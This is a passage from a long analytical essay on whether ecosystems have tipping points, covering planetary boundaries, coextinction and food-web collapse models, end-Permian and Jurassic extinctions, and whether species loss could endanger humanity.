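Results vary more near a threshold because some ecosystems have already shifted and others have not. But in three of the eight datasets the spread of results widened only at the strongest pressure, and in two it narrowed. The other three datasets, on the effects of land-use change on mammals, warming on corals and fertiliser on microbial respiration, were consistent with a threshold. In another dataset, on rainfall and the carbon dioxide that soils release, an apparent break came from a lack of studies at intermediate levels.

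When the team pooled all the datasets, the spread widened only at the most extreme pressures. They compared such pressures to a sledgehammer, since a large enough blow transforms any ecosystem. Weak pressures were not reliably safe, because some sites changed more than fivefold even at the lowest levels.

Hillebrand's team also ran their tests on artificial data with built-in thresholds. With moderate noise, the search for clusters almost always missed them. The test of spread also weakened quickly, unless every simulated ecosystem had the same threshold. The absence of clusters in real data is therefore weak evidence that ecosystems lack two stable states. Forests, lakes and grasslands from different continents would be unlikely to fall into two neat groups.

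The study found that thresholds are rarely detectable in pooled field data, but it did not establish how many exist. Hillebrand's team accept this, but argue that managers can make little use of a threshold nobody can detect. In the 2020 idw press release *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?*, Hillebrand adds that people who wait for a clear tipping point may overlook small losses that gradually change their idea of a healthy ecosystem.

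### Replies and later work

Four researchers replied in 2021 that pooling results cannot overturn the evidence for thresholds in particular ecosystems, because thresholds differ between places and can move over time. An experiment may also be too short or too small to show a threshold. Three of the four researchers were at the Stockholm institute that helped develop the idea of planetary boundaries.

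Short experiments can miss a threshold. In the grazing model, an overstocked pasture declined gently for about 14 years before it collapsed, so a five-year experiment would have recorded only a gradual loss. Experiments on small plots can also miss thresholds, because seeds and animals arrive from the undisturbed land nearby, and disturbing a small plot cannot change rainfall the way losing a large forest might.

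Hillebrand's team had anticipated part of this. Their experiments rarely lasted more than tens of generations of the organisms involved, but they saw no strong reason to expect more thresholds with more time. They also objected that nobody could ever disprove thresholds if the answer were always to wait longer. That objection is fair for thresholds in general, but weaker where researchers can use a known slow feedback, such as the loss of soil from bare ground, to work out how long an experiment should run.

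The two sides also disagree about whether the idea of thresholds is useful. The Stockholm group cite an experiment with Colombian fishers in which knowing that a threshold existed led them to avoid it, even though they could not know its exact position. Hillebrand's team worry that warnings of collapse will look exaggerated if no collapse follows.

Harper, Carrier-Belleau and colleagues (2026), in *Gaps in tipping points research across freshwater, marine, and terrestrial ecosystems*, call tipping points ubiquitous across many ecosystems. This isn't an estimate of frequency, since the paper draws on a panel of thirteen experts chosen for their experience of tipping points. The panel reduced 85 proposed questions to 18 priorities, which still include how to identify the main causes and how far the chance of reversing a shift should influence decisions. Citing Dudney and Suding's *The elusive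 search for tipping points* (2020), the paper also urges researchers to compare lakes, seas and land, which specialists usually study separately.

*Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists* also describes threshold responses as common, but in a milder sense. When insects kill trees in a forest, growth does not always fall in proportion. Some forests lose many trees with little loss of growth, and growth declines markedly only after heavier damage. Such a forest has a threshold, though not necessarily a second stable state.

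By contrast, *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity* (Montoya, Donohue and Pimm, 2018) cites reviews that found tipping points to be rare in nature, along with a critical appraisal of freshwater research. Montoya and Donohue also belonged to Hillebrand's team, so the two sources are not fully independent. Responses that steepen are probably fairly common, and well-demonstrated cases of two stable states much rarer, but nobody has a reliable percentage for either.

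### Whether the whole biosphere could shift

Barnosky, Hadly and colleagues (2012), in *Approaching a state shift in Earth's biosphere*, argued that life on Earth as a whole could cross a threshold and change state, quite plausibly within decades to centuries. Their precedents include the end of the last ice age, when glacial conditions that had lasted about 100,000 years ended within about 3,300 years, and about half of all large mammal species died out, probably partly because of people.

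Barnosky and colleagues also relied on studies of landscapes, in which undisturbed patches may change abruptly once people have disturbed 50 to 90% of the patches around them. If the planet behaves the same way, the remaining wild land could change quickly once people have converted enough of the rest. People had already converted at least 43% of the land to farms and cities. Barnosky and colleagues calculated that, at 0.92 hectares per person, the figure would reach 50% when the population reached 8.2 billion, which they expected by 2025.

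The calculation is itself a linear extrapolation, because it assumes that each additional person takes as much land as the average person did in 2011. For 1700, Barnosky and colleagues used less than a third of that amount per person. They acknowledged a larger uncertainty, that people may learn the critical percentage only in retrospect.

Brook and colleagues doubted that a critical percentage exists. They argued that the global total of an ecological quantity would have a tipping point only if ecosystems everywhere responded alike, pressures were similar everywhere, or changes in one region spread quickly to others. They examined climate change, land-use change, habitat fragmentation and species loss, and concluded that none of the four meets these conditions on land.

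Where habitat fragmentation has a threshold, animals and plants usually reach it when 10 to 30% of their original habitat remains, but the level depends on the species and on what surrounds the fragments. The effects are also local, so losing forest in Brazil does not isolate animals in Borneo. Carbon dioxide does link the continents, but Brook and colleagues judged that shifting vegetation releases far less of it than fossil fuels and deforestation do. Plant diversity has even increased in many regions, because people have introduced more species than have disappeared locally.

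As with the 100 lakes, thousands of abrupt local changes at different times add up to a fairly smooth global trend. A global extinction count could therefore rise steadily even as individual ecosystems collapsed and the people living beside them suffered. Brook and colleagues estimate that perhaps four fifths of ecosystems have gone through at least one human-driven shift over recent millennia.

Their article is an opinion piece based on reasoning about mechanisms, and its conclusion covers only land. They name one marine event that might meet their criteria, the apparently sudden and worldwide disappearance of coral reefs about 200 million years ago, probably because of warming and acidification. Lenton and Williams (2013), in *On the Origin of Planetary-Scale Tipping Points*, point out that past global tipping points were rare and arose from coupled processes across the whole planet, not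 in weakly connected ecosystems. All of Barnosky and colleagues' historical examples also coincided with changes in climate, oceans or atmosphere. A planetary shift therefore seems more plausible through such changes than through land conversion spreading from patch to patch. The proposed critical range of 50 to 90% has little support as a global figure.

### The planetary boundary for extinctions

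In 2009, 28 scientists proposed nine "planetary boundaries", limits on human pressure intended to keep the planet in roughly the condition in which civilisation developed. Their boundary for biodiversity was ten extinctions per million species a year (10 E/MSY). According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017), the actual rate is 10 to 100 times higher.

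Whether the world has crossed this boundary depends on how the extinction rate is calculated. Two recorded extinctions a year among 2.2 million named species is about 0.9 E/MSY, well inside the boundary. The same two among the 180,000 species on the Red List is 11 E/MSY, just outside it. Cowie's estimate from land snails is equivalent to 150 to 260 E/MSY.

Montoya and colleagues called the boundary a purported tipping point and judged it implausible, asking how the rate of extinction, rather than the number of species lost, could make ecosystems collapse. After Polynesians settled Hawaii, so many of the islands' species died out that the global extinction rate for those decades would have been exceptional, but it is hard to see why this should have damaged ecosystems in Africa or Europe. They also feared that a "safe operating space" would encourage people to keep depleting nature up to the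 limit. They wrote that European forest managers trying to avoid a tipping point had been advised to thin woods and plant resilient trees, which endangered old-growth forest.

Johan Rockström, Katherine Richardson and Will Steffen, three of the framework's main authors, replied that Montoya and colleagues had misread it. They wrote that a boundary "is not equivalent to a global threshold or tipping point", and that the framework assumes no global threshold for biodiversity. They included biodiversity because living things help regulate the climate and the water cycle. They also rejected the charge of complacency, arguing that staying within the boundaries would allow almost no further expansion of farmland, which is far stricter than the international target of protecting 17% of land.

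In their rejoinder, *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary*, Montoya, Donohue and Pimm quoted the framework's authors, who had compared a tipping point to a cliff and a boundary to a fence near it. They objected that the terms remained undefined and that Rockström still spoke of tipping points in public talks. Rockström, Richardson and Steffen (2018) replied in *A doubly frustrating exchange* that a 2015 paper had defined every boundary and its measure.

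The published papers on the planetary boundaries framework do not claim that biodiversity has a tipping point. If there is none, the boundary has to be set on some other basis. A limit of 10 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY) can still be defended as a judgement about acceptable risk, but it does not mark a point at which ecosystems fail.

The argument continues. Richardson, Steffen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* that people had crossed six of the nine boundaries. Pimm, Davies and Gittleman (2026) complain in *Out of Africa comes no support for global biodiversity catastrophes* that the measure for biodiversity keeps changing. It now combines extinctions and genetic diversity with the share of plant growth that people take.

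Pimm and colleagues also looked for signs of collapse in 1,623 sets of wildlife counts from Africa, where they thought any collapse should be most visible. About 65% of the sets contained only two to four counts, and some of those sets showed tenfold jumps between neighbouring years, probably because of counting errors. In sets with seven or more counts, populations on average grew or hardly changed. Of the 14 mammal species with the best records, only the black rhino, which poachers kill for its horn, had mostly declining populations.

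The counts are good evidence against a general crash among Africa's monitored wildlife, but weaker evidence against the boundary, because the boundary does not mark a predicted crash. Pimm and colleagues acknowledge that many of these species now occupy only a fraction of their former range, and a population can remain stable inside a reserve after losing most of the land outside it.

### If most damage is gradual

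If ecosystems usually respond gradually, linear extrapolation may work well over short ranges. On the textbook species-area curve, clearing the first 10% of a forest eventually eliminates 2.6% of its species. Extending that rate to 20% clearance predicts a loss of 5.2%, close to the curve's 5.4%. Near complete clearance, the same extrapolation greatly underestimates the loss, even though the curve is smooth and contains no feedback.

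Williamson, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered warming tolerances and the nonlinear risks of biodiversity loss*, argue that ecologists should expect species losses to steepen as temperatures rise, because species that live together often have similar heat limits.

Their evidence includes limits measured in experiments, whereas Trisos and colleagues had inferred them from species' ranges. Among 45 species of dung beetle in a forest in Borneo, the limits ranged from 37 to 43 °C, but 47% of the species had limits within half a degree of 39 °C. The other 53% were spread over the remaining five degrees, averaging about 11% per degree. Extrapolating from that average would underestimate the losses around 39 °C by a factor of four. The limits of 42 tree species at a site in Panama were also clustered, with 62% within one degree of 50 °C.

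Species don't die out immediately after passing their heat limits, and the delays could spread the losses out or bunch them together. If species with low heat limits are also slow to die out, their extinctions may coincide with those of species that reached their limits later. Williamson and colleagues do not know which pattern is more common. Adaptation could also delay the losses without necessarily making them more gradual.

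A steepening curve gives forecasters more evidence than a tipping point does, because each new survey shows the rate rising. A forecast revised every few years will be less wrong than one made once and extended for centuries. Stopping the warming partway also spares the species that have not yet reached their limits.

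## Coextinction and collapse in food webs

Projections based on heat limits count only primary extinctions, which an outside pressure causes directly. A species can also die out because others it depended on have disappeared or declined, which ecologists call coextinction. If northern California's kelp and the abalone that starved without it had lived nowhere else, losing the kelp would have meant two extinctions. How much coextinction adds to a forecast depends largely on how many alternatives each species has to the ones it depends on.

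### The odds of losing every food source

Suppose a beetle eats k species of plant and dies out only when all of them have gone. If a share x of all plant species disappears at random, each of the beetle's plants has a chance x of being among them. The chance that all k have gone is x^k.

| Plant species lost | Beetle eats 1 plant | Beetle eats 3 plants | Beetle eats 10 plants |
|---|---|---|---|
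| 20% | 20% | 0.8% | Almost 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 35% |

Among beetles that eat three plants, losing the first 20% of the plants removes less than 1% of the species. Extrapolating in a straight line from there would give beetle losses of about 4% when 90% of the plants have gone, but the loss at that point is 73%. Losses accelerate without any feedback because the beetles run out of alternative plants. Beetles that eat a single plant die out in proportion to plant losses, so their extinctions start earlier and are steadier than those of generalists, which come late and close together.

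The formula treats the plants' fates as independent, so it often underestimates the risk of coextinction. If a beetle's three plants all have the same heat limit, they disappear together, and its risk when a fifth of plants have gone is 20% instead of 0.8%. The trees at the Panama site have clustered heat limits, so an insect there would gain little protection from feeding on several of them.

An animal may also die out while some of its food remains, because too little is left to support a population. A 2024 study of the Mojave Desert, *Potential extinction cascades in a desert ecosystem*, therefore counted an animal as lost once its feeding links had weakened by more than a set threshold (10 to 40%, depending on the run). Under such a rule, a beetle that eats ten plants but needs six of them has a 3% chance of dying out when a fifth of plants have gone, 15% at three tenths and 62% at half.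 If it could survive on any one of the ten, its chance of dying out with half the plants gone would be 0.1%.

### Removing species from recorded food webs

A food web is a map of which species eat which. In *Network structure and biodiversity loss in food webs*, Dunne, Williams and Martinez (2002) simulated deleting species from 16 recorded webs from lakes, streams, estuaries, a rainforest, a desert and elsewhere. A consumer disappeared only when it had no prey left, and its own predators could then disappear too. They deleted species at random in some runs and started with the species that had the most links to predators and prey in others.

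Deleting well-connected species did more damage in all 16 webs, and the x^k formula helps explain why. If the most widely eaten fifth of plants provides 60% of all feeding links, deleting those plants gives a beetle with three food plants a risk of roughly 0.6^3, or 22%, of losing all three. The risk would be 0.8% if the same number of plants were deleted at random.

The size of the difference depended on connectance, the average share of a web's species that each species eats. The curves Dunne and colleagues fitted to their results give the share of species that has to be deleted before half of all species are gone. Without coextinction, that share would be 50%.

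| Connectance | Best-connected species first | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 8% | 34% |
| 0.10 | 28% | 42% |
| 0.30 | 46% | 49% |

Many webs also had a threshold. At intermediate connectance, deleting the best-connected species had little effect until 20 to 30% of species were gone. After that, each further deletion caused four to eight times as much secondary loss, and deleting another 10 to 30% of species eliminated all the species in the web. With random deletions, losses rose gradually.

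Some of the most severe collapses resulted from how ecologists had drawn the webs. One web started from a single shrub, Scotch broom, and traced the insects that fed on it and the enemies of those insects, so deleting the shrub deletes everything else. But species with few links were sometimes important. In a web of British grasses, deleting two grasses that each fed only one kind of insect led to the loss of nine species, as wasps that lived on other wasps disappeared in turn.

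Dunne and colleagues acknowledged that their rule could overstate coextinction, because animals may switch to prey that nobody had recorded. The rule could also understate coextinction, because it leaves out the habitat that corals and beavers create for species that never eat them. It also leaves out the harm from losing a predator, such as the damage that urchins did to California's kelp after the sea stars had gone.

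Real extinctions follow neither order of deletion. Dunne and colleagues suspected that real extinctions trigger more secondary losses than random deletions would, partly because people hunt and fish large animals near the top of food webs. But most recorded extinctions have been of island species with small ranges, and there is little reason to think these were the best-connected species in their webs.

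### Virtual Earths

In *Co-extinctions annihilate planetary life during extreme environmental change* (2018), the ecologists Giovanni Strona and Corey Bradshaw extended the idea from single food webs to whole planets. They populated 2,000 virtual Earths with invented species, using data on real species to set their temperature limits and feeding habits. Each Earth had 100 to 500 inhabited places with separate food webs, and species could spread between places and adapt a little. Strona and Bradshaw then heated half the Earths and cooled the other half, by up to about 50 °C, until almost nothing could survive.

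Strona and Bradshaw ran each simulated Earth twice. In one run, species died out only when the temperature passed their own limits. In the other, they could also die out for lack of food. Both runs ended in near-total extinction, so the useful comparison is how much diversity lasted and for how long. Ignoring coextinction made life look about five times as robust to heating in the median run, and about three times as robust to cooling. Their summary figure, that coextinction amplifies the direct effects "by up to ten times", is therefore nearer the top of the range than the middle.

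In simulations that included coextinction, global diversity collapsed at around 5 °C of heating or cooling. Even species modelled on tardigrades, microscopic animals known for surviving extreme heat and cold, died out while temperatures were still far from their limits, because the species they fed on had gone extinct.

Heating did particular damage to the simulated food webs because it killed plants before animals. The median upper temperature limit was 23.7 °C for plants and 35.0 °C for animals. But Strona and Bradshaw had no measured upper limits for plants, so they inferred them from where each plant grows. A plant recorded only where summers are cool may well survive warmer ones. This method could therefore account for part of the gap between plants and animals, and part of the resulting collapse.

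The asteroid impact 66 million years ago is another reason for caution about the model's temperature estimates. Strona and Bradshaw cite an estimate that the impact cooled the planet's surface by 16 °C on average, about three times the cooling that ended most life in their model. Birds, mammals, fish and many plants nevertheless survived. Strona and Bradshaw suggest that some regions stayed mild enough to shelter them, whereas the virtual Earths cooled almost evenly. The model is more useful for showing that coextinction can make a collapse happen sooner than for estimating the temperature at which one would happen.

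### Land vertebrates to 2100

In *Coextinctions dominate future vertebrate losses from climate and land use change*, Strona and Bradshaw (2022) later modelled a more plausible future. They simulated food webs of land vertebrates across the globe from 2020 to 2100, using projections of climate and land use. Animals could change their diets as prey disappeared, and newcomers could join a web or drive out its residents. By 2100, the average place had lost 17.6% of its vertebrate species in the intermediate emissions scenario, 13.0% in the lowest and 27.0% in the highest.

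In the intermediate scenario, climate change directly caused about 62% of local extinctions, coextinction 20%, competition from newcomers 14% and changes in land use 4%, so coextinction did not dominate the losses as the paper's title suggests. Adding coextinction and the other food-web effects raised total losses by 34%. The widely quoted increase of 184% applies only to animals above the lowest consumer levels, meaning those that do not live solely on plants or insects. For them, a direct loss of 5% would become about 14%.

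The two percentages differ because plants and insects never run out in the model, so animals that eat them, such as antelopes and swallows, cannot starve. Strona and Bradshaw say this assumption may be too optimistic, so 34% may be too low. But the model takes each species' climate limits mainly from conditions within its range between 2015 and 2019, so it may overstate losses for the same reason as the projections by Trisos and colleagues.

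The losses are also local, so a species that vanishes from one square of the map may still live in the next. The species are virtual, and each combines traits from real animals but corresponds to none of them. For both reasons, the result cannot be turned into a list of global extinctions.

In every scenario, Strona and Bradshaw found faster losses before 2050 than after, although coextinction might be expected to make losses accelerate. With the highest emissions, the average place lost 10.8% of its species in the first 30 years. Extending that pace to 2100 gives 28.8%, slightly more than the model's 27.0%. With the lowest emissions, the same calculation gives 16% instead of 13%. One likely reason is that the most vulnerable species go first. A straight-line projection would be reasonable here and would, if anything, overestimate the losses.

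### Diet switching and spare species

Biologists have documented few coextinctions, and even the familiar examples are uncertain. Haast's eagle, a giant bird of prey in New Zealand, hunted moa, flightless birds that Polynesian settlers wiped out within a couple of centuries of arriving. The eagle disappeared at about the same time. Hunger is the obvious explanation, but the settlers had also burned much of the forest. The louse *Columbicola extinctus* was long a standard case of coextinction because it was thought to have died out with its host, the passenger pigeon, in 1914. Zoologists later found it living on the band-tailed pigeon.

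The shortage of examples is weak evidence that coextinction is rare. The most dependent species are parasites and specialist insects, which few people look for. A butterfly that dies out after its food plant can also be listed as extinct on the Red List without being identified as a coextinction. But the louse shows how easily biologists can overestimate dependence when they know only part of an animal's diet or range of hosts.

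An ecosystem can also keep working after losing species if others do the same job. Ecologists call this functional redundancy. Williams, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Co‐Extinctions and Co‐Compensatory Species Responses to Climate Change Moderate Ecosystem Futures*, studied worms, clams and other animals on the floor of the Barents Sea, north of Norway. These animals mix the sediment as they burrow and feed, which matters for the rest of the marine ecosystem. The team used samples from six stations along a line from colder to warmer water, and treated the southern communities as a guide to what warming might do to the northern ones.

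One study simulated the loss of species in order of vulnerability, first without other effects, then with coextinction, and finally with surviving species increasing and new ones arriving from nearby. Coextinction made sediment mixing decline more steeply. Compensation by other species softened the decline but made the outcome less predictable, because it depended on which species were lost and which replaced them. The greatest losses of mixing tended to come at low levels of environmental change, even when many species compensated.

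Williams and colleagues inferred the dependencies in this model by assuming that species depended on one another if their total weights rose and fell together across 24 samples. They kept only the strongest correlations, but two worm species that prefer the same mud would also pass this test even if neither needed the other. They concluded that the effects of species loss on how ecosystems work appear "gradual and cumulative", which is close to what Hillebrand's team found in field experiments.

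Simple deletion models leave out the harm that predators can do by switching prey. When a predator loses one kind of prey and survives by eating more of another, it puts extra pressure on the second. If the second prey then declines, the predator turns to a third. Switching protects the predator but can spread the damage to other species.

### Mass extinction as a power-grid failure

In Peter Brannen's 2017 article for The Atlantic, Douglas Erwin, a palaeontologist at the Smithsonian Institution, compares mass extinctions to the blackout of August 2003. Several power lines failed in Ohio, the current shifted to other lines and overloaded them, and within hours about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. Erwin says food webs and power grids pose the same mathematical problem, and that ecosystems collapse very rapidly during mass extinctions. On this view, failures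 within the food web cause many of the extinctions.

Erwin tells Brannen in the same article that if people really had started a sixth mass extinction, "there's no point in conservation biology", because the collapse would already be impossible to stop. He objects to comparing the damage so far with the worst events in the fossil record, but does not deny that people have done great damage or that more extinctions will follow.

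Erwin's conclusion depends on cascading food-web collapse, which the usual definition of a mass extinction does not require. If people cleared habitat steadily until 75% of species had gone, the loss would count as a mass extinction even if no food web collapsed in a cascade. Stopping the clearing halfway would save many species, though not those already in extinction debt. Erwin's blackout comparison also suggests that a cascade might be stopped, since he says that in hindsight the blackout should have been easy to contain. Whether a mass extinction can still be stopped depends on how much of it is a cascade and how early people act.

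### Two stages in the end-Permian sea

The end-Permian extinction, about 252 million years ago, is the best available test of Erwin's idea. If collapsing food webs caused most of the losses, the fossils should show the webs failing before or while most species disappeared.

Peter Roopnarine and colleagues looked for this pattern in marine fossils from South China (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *The stability and collapse of marine ecosystems during the Permian-Triassic mass extinction*). They sorted species into guilds, groups that get food in similar ways, and simulated plausible food webs from before, during and after the extinction. They then tested how far disturbances would spread through each web.

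More than half of the diversity disappeared in the first phase, yet the webs became only slightly less stable. Stability collapsed about 61,000 years later. In a 2023 press release from the California Academy of Sciences, Roopnarine explains that the first phase mainly removed redundant species and left enough to perform the essential functions. When further environmental disturbances came, the webs no longer had the redundant species to protect them.

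The x^k formula gives the same pattern, because a guild disappears only when all its species do. If every guild had three species, losing half of all species at random would remove 12.5% of guilds, and with ten species in each it would remove 0.1%. The early losses therefore look more like direct killing by a changing environment than like Erwin's blackout, which fits the later collapse better. In the Permian sea, an extinction count would have passed 50% before the food web collapsed.

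In *Can ancient food webs help predict biodiversity collapse?*, Caton reports that Richard Twitchett, a palaeontologist at the Natural History Museum in London, doubts that anyone can reconstruct these webs. Twitchett points out that most marine organisms have soft bodies and rarely fossilise. The fossils also came from sites spread over thousands of square kilometres, so some of the supposed predators and prey probably never met. He adds that there is little evidence that whole functional groups disappeared worldwide, even if they did in South China.

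A later study, *Modeling Method Enhances Temporal Resolution of Deep-Time Food Web Stability Evolution* (Huang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), addresses part of this objection by using a single site, Meishan in eastern China. It used 4,653 fossil records of 503 species to estimate when each species appeared and disappeared there, and built a food web for every 5,000 years. Diversity fell quickly, then slowly, then quickly again. Food-web structure changed little until the final phase, when it broke down abruptly.

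There may have been some warning, because small disturbances in the simulations were already causing more secondary extinctions during the slow phase than before, even though the webs' structure had hardly changed. But the study still lacks soft-bodied animals, and its feeding links come from the earlier work, so it is not an independent check. "Abrupt" also means something different here than it does for a power grid. The webs are 5,000 years apart, so we cannot tell from the record whether the collapse took a decade or thousands of years.

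### How much the environment explains by itself

Models without a food web can reproduce an important feature of the end-Permian extinction. Warm water holds less oxygen, while most marine animals need more oxygen as they warm up, so heating can make a habitat unusable. *Selectivity of mass extinctions* (Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues, 2023) describes simulations in which losses were heaviest at high latitudes, as in the fossil record. Tropical species already lived in warm, low-oxygen water and could find more of it elsewhere, while cold habitats near the poles disappeared.

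That result suggests that heat and lack of oxygen were major causes of death, but it doesn't show that coextinction was unimportant. Modellers compare their simulations with end-Permian fossils to set how much habitat a species can lose before it dies out, so this figure would also reflect any extinctions caused by loss of prey. Payne and colleagues say that separating the two causes remains a challenge.

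Simple arithmetic suggests that cascades can be larger when the environment kills species at several levels of a food web at once. Suppose that every plant-eater eats three plant species, every predator eats three plant-eating species, and all losses are independent. If half the plant species disappear, 12.5% of plant-eaters lose all their food, but only about 0.2% of predators do. If heat also kills half of the plant-eating species directly, about 18% of predators lose all their food. A warming sea would affect every level, but many simulations remove only the species at the bottom.

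### A smaller extinction in Yorkshire

Another test comes from a less severe event about 183 million years ago, when volcanic eruptions warmed the planet and parts of the ocean lost much of their oxygen. Roughly 60% of marine species disappeared from what is now the Yorkshire coast. In *Extinction cascades, community collapse, and recovery across a Mesozoic hyperthermal event*, Dunhill, Zarzyczny and colleagues (2024) used 38,670 fossils to reconstruct the food web before the event. They inferred who could eat whom from body size, movement, feeding habits and where each animal lived. They removed species from this food web in 13 different ways and compared what remained with fossils from after the event.

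The best match came from first removing animals that lived in the sediment, as a lack of oxygen near the seabed would have done. Crustaceans, relatives of starfish and other predators then died out in the simulation because they had lost their prey. This makes coextinction plausible. However, all 13 scenarios included cascades, so the comparison helps to identify which animals died first but cannot show that cascades happened. Low oxygen might also have killed the seabed predators directly, because active hunters need plenty of oxygen.

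Despite the losses, Dunhill and colleagues found that the food web was about as robust to further random extinctions immediately after the event as it had been before. Its robustness fell further during the early recovery, when many open-water predators depended on relatively few animals lower in the food web. A large local extinction therefore does not always make a food web fragile immediately. The full recovery took about seven million years. After the end-Permian extinction, ecosystems on land remained unbalanced for about ten million years, according to the University of Bristol's *New study investigates how life on land recovered after "The Great Dying"*.

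These recovery times support Erwin's view that a mass extinction could not be repaired on any human timescale, but they do not show that one could not be stopped. If the Chinese reconstructions are right, about 60,000 years passed between the first great loss of species and the collapse of the food webs, and for most of that time the surviving species kept the webs working. Saving those species would have mattered a great deal. One ancient event cannot establish Huang's claim, in the California Academy of Sciences release, that a similar collapse today is inevitable unless people reverse biodiversity loss. Losses since 1500 are also much smaller, at 13% even by Cowie's high estimate, than the loss of more than half of species that preceded the Permian collapse.

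## From species loss to human catastrophe

The third step of the straight-line argument is that harm to people stays small until most species are gone. Whether this is true depends on the kind of harm, which could be human extinction, civilisational collapse or severe regional disaster. In a civilisational collapse, states, trade and large-scale farming would break down across most of the world, though many people might survive. A severe regional disaster would bring mass death, hunger or ruin to one part of the world while the rest carried on. Writers on ecological collapse often confuse these, treating a regional disaster as evidence that civilisation is in danger, or humanity's likely survival as evidence that little can go wrong.

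### Harm without extinction

Tens of millions of vultures once cleared away India's dead cattle. In the 1990s farmers began treating cattle with diclofenac, a cheap painkiller that poisons vultures when they eat the carcasses, and the most common vulture species declined by more than 95%. Carcasses were left to rot, and feral dogs, which spread rabies, had more to eat. The economists Eyal Frank and Anant Sudarshan compared death rates in districts with suitable vulture habitat with those in other districts, and estimated that the decline led to about 500,000 extra human deaths between 2000 and 2005. The estimate is reliable only if death rates in the two groups of districts would otherwise have followed similar trends. Even if the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, it would be a disaster, and it occurred without any vulture species going extinct.

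People depend on how many animals and plants live near them, which the global number of species hardly measures. Suppose ten islands each have 100 species found nowhere else, or 1,000 in all. Traders carry species between the islands until the same 100 live on all of them and the rest have died out. The world has lost 90% of these species, yet each island still has 100 and may have as much fruit, timber and clean water as before. Suppose instead that the same 100 species live on all ten islands from the start, and people strip nine of the islands bare. No species has gone extinct, but the people on those nine islands have lost nearly everything they got from nature.

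Real losses fall between these two cases. The slender-billed curlew's extinction did no obvious harm to anyone's food or water, while the collapse of Newfoundland's cod put about 30,000 people out of work and added nothing to the extinction count.

### How few species could keep people alive

Tandena Wagner (2026) defends the third step in *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. Wagner argues that a small fraction of species could supply what people need to survive, that losing the rest would take thousands of years, and that devastated areas recover without degrading neighbouring ones. Wagner works on protecting biodiversity and thinks it very valuable for reasons other than existential risk.

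The first premise is that 5,000 to 100,000 species are needed. To estimate this, Wagner listed the benefits people draw from nature, such as flood control and pollination, and judged how many species each one requires in a region, usually between one and 20. Wagner then multiplied the regional total by the number of types of ecosystem in the world, which is about 85 or 500 depending on how finely one divides them. This gave 7,480 species in the low case (88 per region) and 81,500 in the high case (163 per region), or 0.09% and 0.94% of all species.

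These inputs are rough judgements. For flood control, the list allows 15 plants per region, five to anchor the river bank and ten to slow the water higher up. Wagner admits that the pest control figure is a guess and that the list omits some benefits, including the supporting processes on which the others depend. The minimum is uncertain, and the post also gives figures of about 25 species, from a project to build a closed life-support system, and 10% of all species, which Wagner describes as someone else's arbitrary estimate. Wagner's percentages imply a total of about 8.7 million species, so 10% would be 870,000.

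A more basic limit is that the estimate concerns "a handful of humans". A few people may well be able to live on a few thousand species, which would make human extinction from species loss alone very unlikely. But it doesn't follow that eight billion people could eat, or that civilisation would continue.

The estimate also assumes that the right species survive. Suppose a region has 50 species that can do a certain job and needs any five of them. If the region loses 80% of its species at random, there is a 98% chance that at least five of the 50 remain. If it loses 90%, the chance is 57%, and if it loses 99%, about one in 7,000. A few carefully chosen species could therefore be enough, but many more would have to survive if the losses were random. People can choose to some extent. They already look after crops, livestock and honeybees, and wheat, rice and maize provide over 40% of the calories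 people eat. Wagner reasonably expects them to take care of any other species that became essential, provided they know which ones those are.

The second premise, that losing the other 99% is thousands of years away, is based on the present rate staying constant. An appendix to the post gives 7,000 years, but that would fall to about 250 if yearly losses grew by 2% a year.

### Diversity as insurance

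Another forum user objected that Wagner's species counts traded long-term resilience for short-term efficiency. Species that do the same job often respond differently to a shock, so one tree species may survive a drought that kills another. Investors spread their money across many companies for the same reason.

Suppose that several species pollinate a crop, and that each one's contribution varies by 30% from year to year (the standard deviation). If n equally important species vary independently, their combined contribution varies by 30%/√n. If they tend to have good and bad years together, spreading the work helps less:

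| Species sharing the work | Variation if independent | Variation if partly in step (correlation of 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% |
| 9 | 10% | 17% |
| 100 | 3% | 15% |

The post's author guessed in reply that the first few species bring most of the benefit. The author accepted that the estimate had left out resilience, and suggested having at least three to five species for each job. Even a tenfold increase, the author estimated, would raise the requirement to at most about a fifth of all species.

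A study published in October 2026 suggests that benefits often level off later than this. *A menos especies, menos servicios ecosistémicos y mayores riesgos* (El Pregonero, 2026) reports that researchers led by King's College London and Imperial College London combined 222,829 data points from 423 earlier studies. *Nature Has No Understudies* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) reports that most benefits, including pollination and carbon capture, kept increasing with each added species across the range of the data. The benefits that did level off did so at a median of about four species in fresh water, 14 on land and 23 in the sea.

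Those medians are close to Wagner's one to 20, so the post's inputs look plausible for the benefits that level off. For the others, each lost species means somewhat less pollination or stored carbon. This harm starts with the first losses, contrary to the third step of the straight-line argument, but a gradual decline in a benefit is much less severe than losing it entirely.

### Whether damage spreads

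Volcanic eruptions have buried whole landscapes, the US military sprayed Vietnam's forests with the herbicide Agent Orange, and mining companies have blasted the tops off mountains. Wagner notes that neighbouring ecosystems did not collapse in any of these cases, and that the damaged areas tend to recover within 40 to 80 years. This is good evidence that destroying one ecosystem does not usually cause neighbouring ones to collapse.

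The recovery of devastated land is weaker evidence about a world in which most ecosystems are damaged at once, because that recovery depends partly on seeds and animals arriving from healthy land nearby. Wagner accepts that weakened ecosystems would probably be more prone to cascading collapse, but has a general feeling that the danger is small until a habitat has lost about 80% of its biodiversity.

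Wagner also searched for the worst documented collapses and found six, including California's kelp forests and the drying of the Amazon. None seemed to have caused an adjacent ecosystem to collapse. But clearing parts of the Amazon dries the forest downwind, and this counts as damage within one ecosystem only because people treat the whole basin as one.

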